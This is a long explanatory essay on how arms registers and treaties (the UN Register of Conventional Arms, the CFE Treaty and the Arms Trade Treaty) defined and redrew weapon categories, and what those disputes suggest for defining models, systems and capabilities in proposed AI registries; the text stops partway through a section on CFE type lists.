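# Definitional disputes in arms registers and what they mean for AI capability registries

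## What arms registers and AI registries record

An arms register is a standing record of weapons that governments declare to one another, usually once a year and in categories agreed in advance. An artificial intelligence (AI) registry, a newer idea, would be a comparable record of AI systems that developers declare to a government. Both depend on definitions. An official completing an arms return has to know whether a given vehicle counts as a tank, and a company would have to know whether its software has a capability that the law requires it to declare. States have argued for more than three decades over how to define the weapons they declare, and their arguments bear on how the definitions in an AI registry might be written.

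### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

The arms register with the widest membership is the UN Register of Conventional Arms (the UN Register), which covers tanks, aircraft, warships and similar weapons but not nuclear, chemical or biological ones. The UN General Assembly created it on 9 December 1991 through resolution 46/36 L, *Transparency in Armaments* (1991), by 150 votes to none, with two abstentions. The resolution gives the Register's purpose as preventing "excessive and destabilizing accumulation of arms". It also reaffirms that states may acquire weapons to defend themselves, so the Register does not prohibit anything. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the Register's founders took no position against arms sales and hoped that openness would encourage restraint, partly because the public could then press governments whose sales looked irresponsible.

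Each year a state reports how many items it imported and exported in the previous calendar year in seven categories: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers. Experts have since adjusted several of the category descriptions, and states may now add small arms. Exporters name the recipient and importers name the supplier, so every sale should appear in two reports.

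That double entry lets readers compare the declarations. Suppose one state reports exporting forty tanks and the buyer reports importing twenty-five. The buyer may be hiding the other fifteen, they may have arrived in January and belong in the next return, or the buyer's officials may have classified fifteen lighter vehicles in the shipment as armoured combat vehicles. Unless both governments apply the same definition in the same way, a neighbour reading the two returns cannot tell an honest difference in classification from concealment, and the Register loses much of its value for building confidence.

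Reporting is voluntary. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, counts 175 states that have reported at least once and says the Register covers about 90 percent of the world's arms trade by volume. High coverage doesn't require wide participation, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently and an exporter's return puts a sale on record even if the buyer files nothing. Most UN members have not reported in recent years. According to UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), 75 states reported in 2025 and 71 in 2024.

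Many of the states that send no return have nothing to declare. UNODA asks them to send a nil return, which states this, because a missing return could mean that a state had no trade to report, lacked the staff to report it or was keeping it secret. A review by a group of government experts (United Nations, 2016) found that 53 percent of the 113 returns in 2007 were nil returns, against 25 percent of the 52 in 2012. The number of nil returns therefore fell from about 60 to 13, which accounts for roughly three quarters of the decline in returns. The review also found that 69 of the 163 states that had supported the General Assembly's resolutions on the Register in 2011 or 2013 sent no report between 2011 and 2015. To reduce the number of missing returns, the experts recommended a "rolling" nil return, valid for up to three years, which UNODA now accepts.

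The Register asks states to report arms imports and exports, but only invites them to report their holdings and their purchases from domestic factories. A country that imports its tanks therefore reveals its purchases, while one that builds its own need not. The 2016 experts considered whether states stayed away because they found this discriminatory. Between 2012 and 2015, an average of only ten governments a year reported on national production. Leading AI developers build their own models, so a registry that copied the Register's core and recorded only transfers would miss most of what it was meant to record. States have made the least use of the part of the Register that most resembles an AI registry.

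### Treaties that set ceilings

A limitation treaty goes further than a register by capping the number of weapons each party may hold in each category and requiring parties to remove or destroy any excess. Definitions therefore matter much more. Putting a vehicle in the wrong category of a register makes the published figure misleading, but under a treaty the category can determine whether the state may keep the vehicle. Governments therefore have reason to dispute every word of a definition and to design equipment around the wording once they have agreed on it.

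The main example for conventional weapons is the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (the CFE Treaty), which is still the richest source of worked-out definitions because its negotiators had to settle in detail what counted. It set equal limits for NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact on five kinds of weapon between the Atlantic and the Urals, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*. Its parties destroyed more than 72,000 pieces of equipment, according to the association's *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty*. The treaty no longer limits anything in practice. Russia's withdrawal took effect on 7 November 2023, and Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* describes the treaty as having collapsed that year. The United States suspended its obligations from 7 December 2023, as announced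 in Sullivan's *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension* (2023), and NATO allies did the same. A successor looks distant. In December 2026 Yulia Zhdanova, who heads a Russian arms control delegation, told Russian state media that talks with the West on conventional arms were unworkable until the parties addressed the root causes of the present security crisis, according to Sputnik Brasil's *Rússia afirma que crise de segurança inviabiliza diálogo sobre armas* (2026).

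### What an AI registry would list

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest proposal for an AI registry. National governments would keep a central database of the most advanced models. Developers would have to register a model before releasing it to the public, then confirm or update the entry twice a year. States report to the UN Register so that other states will trust them, and anyone can read the returns online. The proposed AI registry, by contrast, is mainly meant to let governments see what companies are building, know whom to hold responsible and have a basis for later rules, and its contents would be largely confidential. Some jurisdictions have since brought reporting duties for AI developers into force.

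An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's output fits the developer's chosen examples or goals. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in this process. For example, ten thousand chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations per second for 100 days perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Compute appeals to rule-makers because a developer can calculate it from its own records without testing the model.

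Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller amount of data, for instance to make a general model better at medical questions. It costs far less than the original training, and anyone who has the model's weights can do it. Some developers publish their weights, known as open weights, for anyone to run and alter. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access.

A model can also do more without any change to its weights. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, a memory or repeated attempts at a task. A model that can only describe a repair to a computer program may, inside a scaffold, make the repair, run the program and try again if it fails. Testers therefore have to choose how much effort to put into elicitation, which means using better instructions, tools and further training to bring out the most a model can do. A model that fails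 when asked one plain question may succeed with a worked example and ten attempts, so a failed test may show only that the testers did not find a method that works.

An AI registry could list any of four things, and the choice affects what it would catch.

The obvious thing for an AI registry to record is the model. A model has a name, a size and a training history, and McKernon and colleagues build their registry around it. But it is hard to decide when one model becomes another, since a developer may produce dozens of fine-tuned versions. McKernon and colleagues suggest grouping models into families and letting developers maintain entries only for the most capable member on each measure of capability.

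A registry could instead list systems, meaning a model together with its scaffold, filters and the product around it. Systems are closer to what people use. But a hundred firms may build on one model, and many of them will know little about how its developer trained it.

Listing developers would be simpler, because there are fewer companies than products, and companies have addresses and can be reached by a court. McKernon and colleagues point out that ordinary company registration already works this way, because a company must name someone who can receive legal papers. But a government could not learn from a list of developers what any of their models can do.

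The last candidate is the capability, an ability such as finding unknown security flaws in other people's software, which a developer would have to declare whenever one of its models had it. Of the four candidates, this is the closest to what governments worry about, but it is also the hardest to define, because whether a model has an ability depends on scaffolds and elicitation as well as on the model itself. McKernon and colleagues approach capabilities indirectly. They would have developers submit the results of any evaluations already run and a description of what the model is for, along with the developer's details, the model's size and the training compute. A government would then learn about the abilities a developer had chosen to test, but might not learn about others.

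### Disputes that recur

The same disputes arise in every kind of register, including where a category ends. The founding text of the UN Register counted a warship only from 850 tonnes, so states could transfer a gun-armed patrol vessel of 840 tonnes without reporting it. Similarly, a rule that covered only AI models above a set amount of training compute would leave out a model just below that threshold, however capable it was.

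Another dispute concerns items that also have civilian uses. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declare listed chemicals and the plants that handle them each year, and many of these serve ordinary industry. The treaty's implementing body, the OPCW (2026), received declarations of such activity from 66 states by the March 2026 deadline. The problem is sharper for an AI model that finds flaws in software, because a company repairing its own programs and a thief breaking into them need much the same skill.

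Governments also disagree about items that an owner could upgrade later. The UN Register's founding text counted a helicopter as an attack helicopter only if it had equipment for guided weapons and a fire control system to aim them, so a buyer could import one without either, install both at home and never report an import in that category. Fine-tuning or a better scaffold could similarly add capabilities to an AI model later.

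Civilian regulators face the same boundary problem and, like arms negotiators, have used thresholds and lists to address it. McKernon and colleagues describe the European Union's chemicals law, which requires companies to register substances they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, and a US programme that works from a named list of dangerous substances. A threshold is easy to apply but also easy to stay just under, while a list is exact when it is written but needs revising whenever somebody makes something new.

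### How software differs from weapons

The arms record transfers only partly to AI, because software can be copied with almost no effort, which affects how items are counted. A state that exports forty tanks has forty fewer, and the buyer cannot copy them, whereas a company that gives its model weights to forty customers still has its own, and each customer can make as many more copies as it can store. The "number of items" column, which is central to a UN Register return, would therefore mean very little for a model. Recording destruction would also be less useful, since deleting one copy doesn't show that the others are gone, and once a developer has published open weights nobody can list everyone who holds them. Where a company sells only access, customers can use the model from anywhere in the world and no item crosses a border.

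A model's abilities also cannot be seen from outside. Inspectors can weigh a tank and measure the bore of its gun, and two honest teams will get the same answer. Weapons have hidden features too, such as an aircraft's electronics, so the difference is one of degree, but it is large. The number of weights and the training compute give a rough idea of a model's scale, but the only way to learn what it can do is to run it. Two competent teams may reach different answers because one put more work into eliciting the model's abilities. An outside body cannot start testing without access that the developer controls, whereas a government that doubts its neighbour's tank figures can at least look at satellite photographs.

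States submit the returns to the UN Register, and a government that discloses its purchases can hope that its neighbours will disclose theirs. AI developers are mostly companies, which compete with one another, regard much of what a registry would collect as trade secrets, and gain no comparable reassurance from a rival's return. However, a national government can fine a company for failing to report, a power the UN does not have over states. McKernon and colleagues propose fines set as a percentage of a developer's annual turnover.

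Companies are also harder to count than states. UNODA knows which governments have sent nothing because it has the full list of UN members. An AI registry has no such list of developers, so the registrar may never have heard of a firm that doesn't file. McKernon and colleagues would partly fill this gap by requiring businesses to check that a developer has registered an advanced model before they use it. That would do little about models that developers keep for their own use.

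## How the UN Register drew and redrew its categories

Under the UN Register, each government decides for itself which of its arms imports and exports belong in which category. The parties to the CFE Treaty had an agreed list of models to consult, but an official completing a Register return works from seven short descriptions. The General Assembly wrote the first versions in 1991, and a panel of technical experts revised them in 1992, before states sent in their first returns. The Assembly has since changed five of the seven on the advice of later expert groups.

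| Category | What counts now | Changes since the first returns |
|---|---|---|
| I. Battle tanks | Armoured fighting vehicles of at least 16.5 tonnes unladen, with a high-velocity direct-fire gun of at least 75 mm | None |
| II. Armoured combat vehicles | Armoured cross-country vehicles that carry four or more infantry soldiers, or have a built-in weapon of at least 12.5 mm or a missile launcher | None |
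| III. Large-calibre artillery | Guns, howitzers, mortars and rocket launchers of at least 75 mm, mainly for indirect fire | Minimum was 100 mm until 2003 |
| IV. Combat aircraft and armed fixed-wing drones | Aircraft "designed, equipped or modified" to attack targets | Separate wording for drones, 2016 |
| V. Attack helicopters and armed rotary-wing drones | As category IV, but also with an integrated system for aiming and fire control | Separate wording for drones, 2022 |
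| VI. Warships | Military vessels and submarines of at least 500 tonnes, and smaller ones equipped to launch missiles or torpedoes with a range of at least 25 km | Minimum was 750 tonnes until 2006 |
| VII. Missiles and launchers | Rockets and missiles with a range of at least 25 km, and their launchers; among ground-to-air missiles, only the shoulder-fired kind | Shoulder-fired missiles added, 2003 |

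Direct fire means shooting at a target the gunner can see, and indirect fire means dropping shells on one out of view. Most of the tests in the table are physical measurements that a foreign attaché can check against the manufacturer's data sheet. They sort equipment without grading it, so a tank from the 1960s and one built last year each count as one tank.

### Aircraft and the test of purpose

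The Register describes combat aircraft by their purpose, because weight and calibre do not separate them from transports or trainers. An aircraft belongs in category IV if it is "designed, equipped or modified" to attack targets with missiles, bombs, guns or other weapons, and any one of the three is enough. "Designed" keeps a fighter in the category even if the exporter ships it without its guns. "Equipped" covers what the aircraft carries on delivery, so a cargo plane with cannon mounted in its side counts even though it was designed for freight. Because of "modified", a government that buys a crop-sprayer converted to carry bomb racks has to report it. Primary trainers, the simple aircraft in which pilots first learn to fly, do not count unless they also meet this test.

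Helicopters must also have the fire control system that the founding text required, so a transport helicopter with a machine gun in the doorway does not count.

A test of purpose leaves more room for argument than a weight limit does, because "designed" refers to what engineers intended. Suppose a manufacturer sells a drone in armed and unarmed versions. An exporter of the unarmed version can argue that it was designed for surveillance, while a neighbour of the buyer can argue that the whole type was designed around its weapon mountings. The Register has no procedure for settling such a dispute.

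The Register treats reconnaissance aircraft differently depending on whether they carry a crew. For manned aircraft, category IV includes versions of combat aircraft that specialise in reconnaissance, electronic warfare or the suppression of air defences. The paragraph on drones does not include such versions. A state should therefore report the import of an unarmed reconnaissance version of a fighter jet, but not of an unarmed surveillance drone with the same range and cameras. The 2022 text on helicopters follows the same pattern. *Scope of items & national control lists* (Holtom, 2025), by the head of the conventional arms programme at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, compares the wordings.

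The report from the experts who wrote the drone paragraph gives no reason for the difference. One likely reason is that a manned reconnaissance jet is usually a modified fighter, which outsiders struggle to tell from the armed version and an air force might convert back. Manufacturers build most surveillance drones for surveillance alone, and counting them would have filled the returns with unarmed equipment, much of it useful to civilians. But an unarmed version of an armed drone raises the same problems as the reconnaissance jet, so this reasoning does not explain treating the two differently.

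### Revision by consensus

These descriptions can be changed only through a review. About every three years, the General Assembly asks the Secretary-General to convene a group of government experts, who examine how the Register is working and recommend changes, which the Assembly then endorses by resolution. The 2016 group had members from 16 states, including China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and met for three separate weeks between April and July. The groups work by consensus, so a single member can keep a proposal out of the recommendations. Outsiders cannot easily tell which member did so, because the group's report lists the members by name but records their arguments anonymously, with phrases such as "the view was noted".

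Four of the ten groups that met between 1994 and 2022 changed the description of a category. Others dealt with procedure. The 1997 group, for instance, moved the reporting deadline from 30 April to 31 May, and the 2000 group proposed a simplified form for nil returns.

The early changes to the categories lowered numerical thresholds. In 2003 the experts cut the minimum calibre for artillery from 100 to 75 mm, which brought in the 81 and 82 mm mortars that many infantry units use. They also added shoulder-fired air-defence missiles "on an exceptional basis". These weapons needed an exception because the missile category excludes ground-to-air missiles and requires a range of at least 25 km, far more than they can fly.

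The founding text set the minimum size for warships at 850 tonnes. The technical panel lowered it to 750, and the 2006 group of experts lowered it to 500.

### A 480-tonne patrol boat

The warship category combines a weight test with an equipment test. To see how they interact, suppose a shipyard exports a 480-tonne patrol boat, just under the weight limit.

| The boat on delivery | Does it count as a warship? |
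|---|---|
| 480 tonnes, guns only | No |
| 480 tonnes, launchers for a missile with a range of 24 km | No |
| 480 tonnes, launchers for a missile with a range of 25 km | Yes |
| 480 tonnes, guns only; the buyer adds launchers for a 25 km missile a year later | No |
| 505 tonnes, guns only | Yes |

Whether the boat is reportable depends on when it is refitted as well as on the missile. If the yard installs the launchers before delivery, both governments should report the boat in category VI and any missiles that come with it in category VII. If the buyer installs the launchers at home, the boat never appears as an import. Imported missiles still do, so a reader of the returns sees a country acquiring long-range missiles without a vessel to fire them from. If the buyer also makes the missiles itself, the return need not show anything. The buyer could volunteer the boat in a statement of its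 military holdings, but only 25 states gave such information in each of 2013 and 2015.

Adding weapons can also change a vessel's weight under the Register. The Register uses standard displacement, which *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (García García, Grand-Clément and Holtom, 2025) defines as the weight of the vessel plus its payload. If new launchers and missiles add 20 tonnes or more to a 480-tonne boat, it reaches 500 tonnes and counts regardless of the missiles' range.

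### Drones in the air and at sea

The experts took much longer to deal with armed drones than with mortars or patrol boats. The 2006 group began discussing drones and the 2009 group continued. The description of combat aircraft did not then mention a crew, so governments could choose whether to read it as covering armed drones. In 2013 the experts settled how to read it by recommending that states report armed drones under the existing categories for aircraft and helicopters, but they left the text unchanged. They did not rewrite category IV until 2016, when they gave it a new heading and a separate paragraph for unmanned aircraft.

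The 2016 group also had draft wording for drones with rotors. The group postponed adding this wording because it had seen little evidence that states were trading such drones, and asked governments to use the form's comments column to identify any they did trade. The wording added to category V in 2022 is almost the same as the draft.

Sixteen years passed between the first discussion and the last change. AI developers release new models several times a year, so a registry that defined a capability only after it was in wide circulation would be out of date most of the time. Defining categories early does have drawbacks, because an empty category makes the form more work to fill in, and experts who write a definition before the equipment exists may describe the wrong thing.

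Armed uncrewed vessels are still largely outside the categories. García García and her colleagues at UNIDIR identified 60 development programmes for uncrewed vessels in 17 countries, and found that almost half of the vessels carry weapons or could carry them. They recorded one attack by such a vessel in 2019 and at least 22 in 2024, nearly all in the Black Sea and the Red Sea. Most of the vessels weigh ten tonnes or less, and none of those with a known weight exceeded 500 tonnes. They also generally lack missiles or torpedoes that reach 25 km, so a navy can buy a fleet of them without reporting any.

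Displacement had served as a rough stand-in for how dangerous a ship was, much as training compute does for what an AI model can do. That stopped working once small craft could carry out serious attacks. García García and colleagues offered four remedies. States could mark vessels as uncrewed in their returns, but this would cover only vessels that already meet the tests, and hardly any uncrewed ones do. Experts could lower the thresholds, but a limit low enough to include a ten-tonne drone would also include many small armed launches with crews. Experts could instead create a subcategory of warships with its own technical tests, like the one for aerial drones, or a new category. Either would let them define the drones by what they do, which would avoid bringing in the crewed launches.

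### What the 2016 group left out

The 2016 review that added fixed-wing drones also considered many other changes but left them for the next group of experts. One proposal would have removed the 16.5-tonne minimum for battle tanks. The experts noted that category II already covers lighter tanks, so the change would mainly have moved vehicles between categories.

Another proposal would have lowered the artillery minimum from 75 mm to 50 or 35 mm and dropped "large-calibre" from the title. Guns that small mostly fire directly at targets the gunner can see, and the experts pointed out that the change would affect the category's focus on indirect fire. They also warned that it would raise the dispute over small arms. The usual UN description of light weapons includes mortars below 75 mm, so lowering the artillery limit alone would have made a 60 mm mortar both artillery and a light weapon.

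For warships, one proposal would have cut the minimum to 150 tonnes, and others would have lowered or removed the range requirement for missiles and torpedoes. At 150 tonnes, the patrol boat in the example would count on every line of the table. Similar proposals for category VII would have lowered or removed its 25 km minimum range and admitted ground-to-air missiles. The United Nations report lists these proposals without the arguments for or against them. Removing the minimum range would have added short-range anti-tank missiles, which armies buy in large numbers and which already fall partly within the description of light weapons. Many governments regard air defence as protective, so long-range air-defence missiles fit badly with one view in the group, that the seven categories consist of weapons "indispensable to offensive operations". The experts also left out tankers, transports and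 command aircraft, which support combat but do not attack.

### The dispute over small arms

The longest argument has been over whether to add small arms and light weapons, such as rifles, pistols and machine guns, to the Register's seven categories. Small arms are weapons for one person, and light weapons generally need a crew of two or three. Expert groups have debated the question since 2000.

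The Register's expert groups moved towards covering small arms through steps that bound no state. In 2003 they said that states "in a position to do so" could add information about transfers of military small arms, and the 2006 group supplied an optional form for this. The 2009 and 2013 groups both recommended asking governments whether the absence of small arms made the Register less relevant to them. Between 2013 and 2015, only China, Germany, Jamaica, Lebanon, Qatar and the European Union replied.

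By 2016 both sides of the debate over adding small arms to the Register had well-developed arguments. Supporters argued that small arms cause many of the deaths in current conflicts. They also argued that weapons governments buy legally often end up in the illegal trade, so reporting legal transfers helps to trace illegal ones. They thought a Register that included small arms would matter more to African, Latin American and Caribbean governments, which worry more about smuggled rifles than about tanks. Other reporting systems had already added a small-arms category.

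Opponents answered that states might stop reporting if they thought that figures on their infantry weapons exposed too much. They also feared that fewer states could file a nil return, which is an easy way to take part when there are no transfers to report. Many governments import no tanks or warships in a given year, but far fewer import no rifles, so adding small arms would give small administrations more paperwork. Some experts objected that small arms are a problem of civil wars and crime, whereas the Register deals with build-ups of weapons for attacking other states. Supporters replied that the Register exists to identify dangerous accumulations of any type of weapon, and that even an incomplete return is more useful than none.

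The participation record does not support the supporters' claim about relevance very well. African reporting peaked at 17 states, in 2001 and again in 2003, and reporting from Latin America and the Caribbean peaked at 26 states in 2002. The Register had no provision for small arms until the end of 2003. In 2015 no African state reported, and only eight did from Latin America and the Caribbean, though governments had been free to add small arms for over a decade. Something else explains the rise and fall in reporting, plausibly the ten regional workshops on reporting, five of them in Africa, that ran mainly between 2001 and 2006.

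The group compromised on a "seven plus one" formula. States would report small arms alongside the seven categories but on a separate form, as a trial, and the next group would decide whether to create an eighth category. The separate form deals with the objection about nil returns, because a state that traded only small arms can still file a nil report for the seven main categories. UNODA now tells governments that a state that traded nothing in those categories can file a nil report, and that one that traded no small arms either can file a nil "seven-plus-one" report.

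The trial never led to an eighth category. Later groups kept the formula, and the General Assembly still addresses it only to states "in a position to do so". Between 2012 and 2015, before the trial began, about 30 states a year, roughly half of those reporting, already volunteered figures on small arms. Voluntary reporting can evidently gather a good deal of data, but readers can infer even less from a missing small-arms form than from a missing return, because the state never undertook to send the form.

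### The 2024–2025 review and Russia's objection

The group that met in 2024 and 2025 discussed many of the same issues. According to Holtom, it considered proposals to add an eighth category for small arms, lower the tonnage threshold for warships, change the range threshold for missiles, include ground-to-air missiles, add support equipment and create a subcategory for uncrewed vessels.

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/28 by 150 votes to none, with 25 abstentions, compared with two abstentions on the founding resolution. In it the Assembly "decides to adapt the scope of the Register" to the recommendations in the Secretary-General's 2025 report, but that sentence does not name the categories affected.

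The change appears to be small. The ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026) records what the United Kingdom, which had a member in the group, told parties to the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2026. By the British account, the experts had reaffirmed that both manned and unmanned systems count if they meet a category's description. On warships, they had identified small and uncrewed vessels as a priority because the thresholds miss them. They remained divided over support equipment and over the thresholds and exemptions for missiles, and the review had produced "no concrete outcomes". If that is right, the adaptation that the Assembly voted for only clarifies the existing text, and the lower tonnage and the sea-drone subcategory are still proposals.

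Russia's delegate told the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament, on 24 October 2025 that Russia valued the Register as a means of transparency but was "skeptical" about attempts by some countries to expand its scope. The delegate also complained that the Register had served purposes outside its remit, including defining what arms embargoes cover (United Nations, *First Committee, 15th plenary meeting*, 2025).

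The 2016 experts noted that the Security Council had used the Register's descriptions in embargoes only twice, and that it could choose one category, several or all of them as the case required. Even so, this reuse gives states a reason to keep the categories narrow. An expert who agrees to a broader description for the sake of openness may also be widening a future embargo, so a government that expects to be under one, or to sell to a country that is, will object early. AI developers could object to broad definitions in a reporting law for the same reason, if they expected legislators to reuse them later in a licensing law.

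### Fewer returns, and returns that do not match

Opponents of a longer list predicted that it would drive states away, and participation has fallen a long way since 2007. But the timing gives little support to the idea that the categories caused the decline, because none of them changed between 2006 and 2016. Returns fell to a low of 52 in 2012 and numbered only 69, 59 and 54 in the next three years.

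Since the small-arms trial began, returns have partly recovered. UNODA's disarmament yearbook counted 74 in 2023 and 65 in 2024. The 2024 figure later rose to 71, presumably because more returns had come in, and there were 75 in 2025. Some of the recovery may reflect how returns are counted. The 2016 experts intended a rolling nil return to count as participation in each year it covers, so the 75 returns of 2025 are not quite comparable with the 113 of 2007.

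Reporting to the Register has fallen more among importers than among exporters. Between 2012 and 2015 an average of 31 states a year reported exports, about as many as in the four years before, while the average number reporting imports fell from 42 to 27. With only 27 of the 193 UN members reporting imports, most exporters' entries will have had no matching import report. The 90 percent of the arms trade that the Register is said to cover is therefore the share reported by at least one government, and the share confirmed by two must be far lower.

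Even when both governments report, their figures can differ because some states record only export and import licences, so they report what they authorised rather than what crossed the border. Suppose a government licenses the export of forty armoured vehicles in one year and the manufacturer delivers them over the next two. If the exporter reports licences and the buyer reports arrivals, the exporter's return for the first year shows forty vehicles and the buyer's shows none. In 2016 the experts decided to accept licence-based returns, reasoning that they still build confidence, but asked the states concerned to state in the return that the figures refer to licences.

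The officials who compiled the returns are supposed to resolve differences of this kind, and no inspector or secretariat rules on which return is correct. The Register has a list of national contact points so that governments can ask each other about discrepancies. By 2016, 146 states had named a contact at least once, but of the 73 that reported between 2013 and 2015, only 50 had supplied one.

National definitions add further mismatches. Governments commonly draw their figures from their own export-control lists, which they wrote for licensing and based on other models. Holtom found that many parties to the Arms Trade Treaty had adopted the European Union's common military list or the list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting states that coordinate their controls. Other parties have no complete list. El Salvador, Côte d'Ivoire and Togo, which were drawing one up in 2026, told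 the treaty's working group that they found it hard to fit their national categories to the international ones. Officials have to match each item to an international category, and two officials may match the same item differently.

### The Arms Trade Treaty's frozen definitions

The Arms Trade Treaty gave the Register's wording legal force. The treaty took effect on 24 December 2014 and had 116 parties at the end of 2024. It requires them to control their arms exports and to refuse some, and its list of weapons consists of the Register's seven categories plus small arms and light weapons.

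Later changes to the Register do not alter the minimum coverage that the Arms Trade Treaty requires. Under Article 5(3), a party's national definitions of the seven categories "shall not cover less than" the Register's descriptions when the treaty entered into force in December 2014. Definitions of small arms have a similar minimum, based on other UN instruments as of the same date. The article encourages parties to apply the treaty to the broadest range of arms but does not require them to.

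There is a good legal reason for fixing the date. The Register's expert groups include states that have not joined the treaty, and the General Assembly can change the Register by a majority vote. If the treaty had followed the Register, its parties would have been bound by terms that none of their parliaments had approved, and an expert group would have amended the treaty each time it revised a reporting form.

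As a result, the treaty's minimum does not include anything added to the Register since 2014. That excludes the 2016 and 2022 paragraphs that name armed drones. But the December 2014 description of combat aircraft does not require a crew, and the experts had already recommended in 2013 that states report armed drones under it. A party can therefore cite the lack of explicit wording to leave drones out, or the 2013 recommendation to include them. According to UNODA's *Armed uncrewed systems*, some parties have included them in their treaty reports. There is less room for argument about uncrewed boats, since Small Arms Survey, a research organisation, told the treaty's working group in 2026 that they are outside the treaty's scope.

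A change to the Register's warship category would not have changed the treaty either. If the 150-tonne proposal had succeeded in 2016, the Register would now cover a gun-armed patrol boat of 480 tonnes, but a treaty party could still export it without the controls that the treaty requires for warships.

Control Arms, a coalition of campaign groups that promoted the treaty, thinks the list was a problem from the start. Its *ATT Scope* (2026) says critics already considered the list too limited and out of date when states adopted the treaty, because it copied categories from 1991. Control Arms also objects that the treaty covers explosive weapons only if they are linked to an item on the list. In August 2026 it asked the parties for a review of the scope and for "concrete mechanisms" to close the gaps, and complained that further dialogue without decisions would lead nowhere (Control Arms,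 *CSP12 Document Summaries*, 2026). Many parties have more basic concerns, and some warned the working group in 2026 against concentrating on new technology while small arms and components remained their main difficulty.

The treaty's parties can now tick a box on their annual report that lets UNODA use it as the basis for their Register return, so that officials don't have to report the same trade twice. If a party has kept to the 2014 minimum in its treaty report and left out its imports of armed drones, its Register return may omit them too, although the Register's description of category IV has explicitly covered them since 2016.

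## How the CFE Treaty told a counted vehicle from its look-alike

A vehicle's category under the CFE Treaty could decide whether an army had to scrap it, so the 22 states that signed in November 1990, sixteen from NATO and six from the Warsaw Pact, supplemented the treaty's written definitions. They agreed on lists of the models that counted, exchanged photographs of them, and gave one another the right to send inspectors who could look inside a doubtful vehicle.

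### The ceilings

The treaty came into force on 9 November 1992. The two groups of states then had 40 months to bring their equipment between the Atlantic and the Urals under the same five ceilings. No state could hold more than about a third of the two groups' combined total.

| Category | Ceiling for each group | Limit for any one state |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 |
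| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 |

According to the White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991), which President George H. W. Bush sent to the US Senate with the treaty, the limit for single states would in practice affect only the Soviet Union. The treaty also allowed no more than 18,000 of the 30,000 armoured combat vehicles to be of the two more heavily armed kinds, so it mattered which kind a state declared as well as how many.

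A state above its limits had to destroy the excess or convert it in ways the treaty laid down. Suppose an army is 1,000 troop carriers over its limit if every vehicle with a troop carrier's hull counts, and 600 of those vehicles are radio vans and workshops. The army has to dispose of 1,000 vehicles if the definition depends on the hull, but only 400 if it depends on whether infantry can ride inside. The states on the other side want to know that the 600 really are radio vans and workshops, because one purpose of the treaty was to remove the means of launching a surprise attack, including troop carriers.

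### Weight, calibre and role

Article II of the treaty, in the official text published as HMSO's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), combines physical measurements with descriptions of what each weapon is for. The main definitions for ground equipment are these:

| Kind | Role | Gun | Minimum unladen weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tank | Heavy direct fire, with good protection and mobility; not mainly a troop carrier | At least 75 mm, able to turn full circle | 16.5 tonnes |
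| Armoured personnel carrier | Carries a combat infantry squad | As a rule, under 20 mm | None |
| Armoured infantry fighting vehicle | Mainly carries a squad, which can normally fire from inside | Cannon of at least 20 mm | None |
| Heavy armament combat vehicle | Any other armoured combat vehicle with a large direct-fire gun | At least 75 mm | 6 tonnes |
| Artillery | Mainly indirect fire at ground targets | At least 100 mm | None |

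The three kinds of vehicle in the middle of the table make up the category of armoured combat vehicles. Light tanks under 16.5 tonnes are also in this category, as heavy armament combat vehicles.

Unladen weight excludes ammunition, fuel, crew and removable armour, so two teams that weigh the same tank on different days should get the same figure. A designer could exploit the rule by adding a tonne of removable armour to a 16-tonne vehicle, which would still fall below the tank threshold.

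The negotiators gave the general description of a tank priority over the measurements. The White House told the Senate that a new vehicle that did a tank's job with a smaller but more capable gun "might very well be deemed a battle tank", and that the parties could then change the measurements to include it. The measurements describe tracked vehicles, but Italy was developing a wheeled one, the Centauro, and the negotiators had already agreed that it would count as a tank when it entered service. They also added a sentence covering any future wheeled vehicle that met the other criteria.

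An AI reporting law could work the same way, with a compute threshold as the everyday test and a description of the worrying capability that takes precedence over it. A regulator could then require a report on a model that was below the threshold but had the capability. However, a developer just below the threshold could no longer be sure that its model was exempt.

The artillery definition needed a similar judgement about a Soviet 100 mm anti-tank gun that could also deliver indirect fire, though not accurately. The gun met the definition's calibre test and arguably its role test. The negotiators left it out because of its inaccuracy, but agreed that any future large-calibre direct-fire gun with an "effective" indirect-fire capability would count as artillery.

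Some vehicles still fit the definitions awkwardly. An armoured scout car with a 30 mm cannon and no room for a squad matches none of the three kinds of armoured combat vehicle, because it carries too few soldiers for two of them and its gun is too small for the third. It does meet the category's general description, a self-propelled vehicle with armour and cross-country ability, which the White House read as taking precedence over the three kinds. Its owner and a neighbouring state could therefore disagree about whether it counts, each with a respectable case.

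### How the lists worked

The parties reduced arguments over which vehicles counted by agreeing on lists of named types. The treaty's *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990) lists the types of equipment that each side had when it signed, and separates those the treaty limited from those it did not.

The treaty starts with lists of the types it limits. The tank list has 21 names, from the T-34 of the Second World War to the American M-1. Each name covers "all models and versions" of that type, so the entry "M-60" includes every later variant of the American M-60 tank. An army could not take a tank out of the count by fitting a new engine and adding a new suffix to its name.

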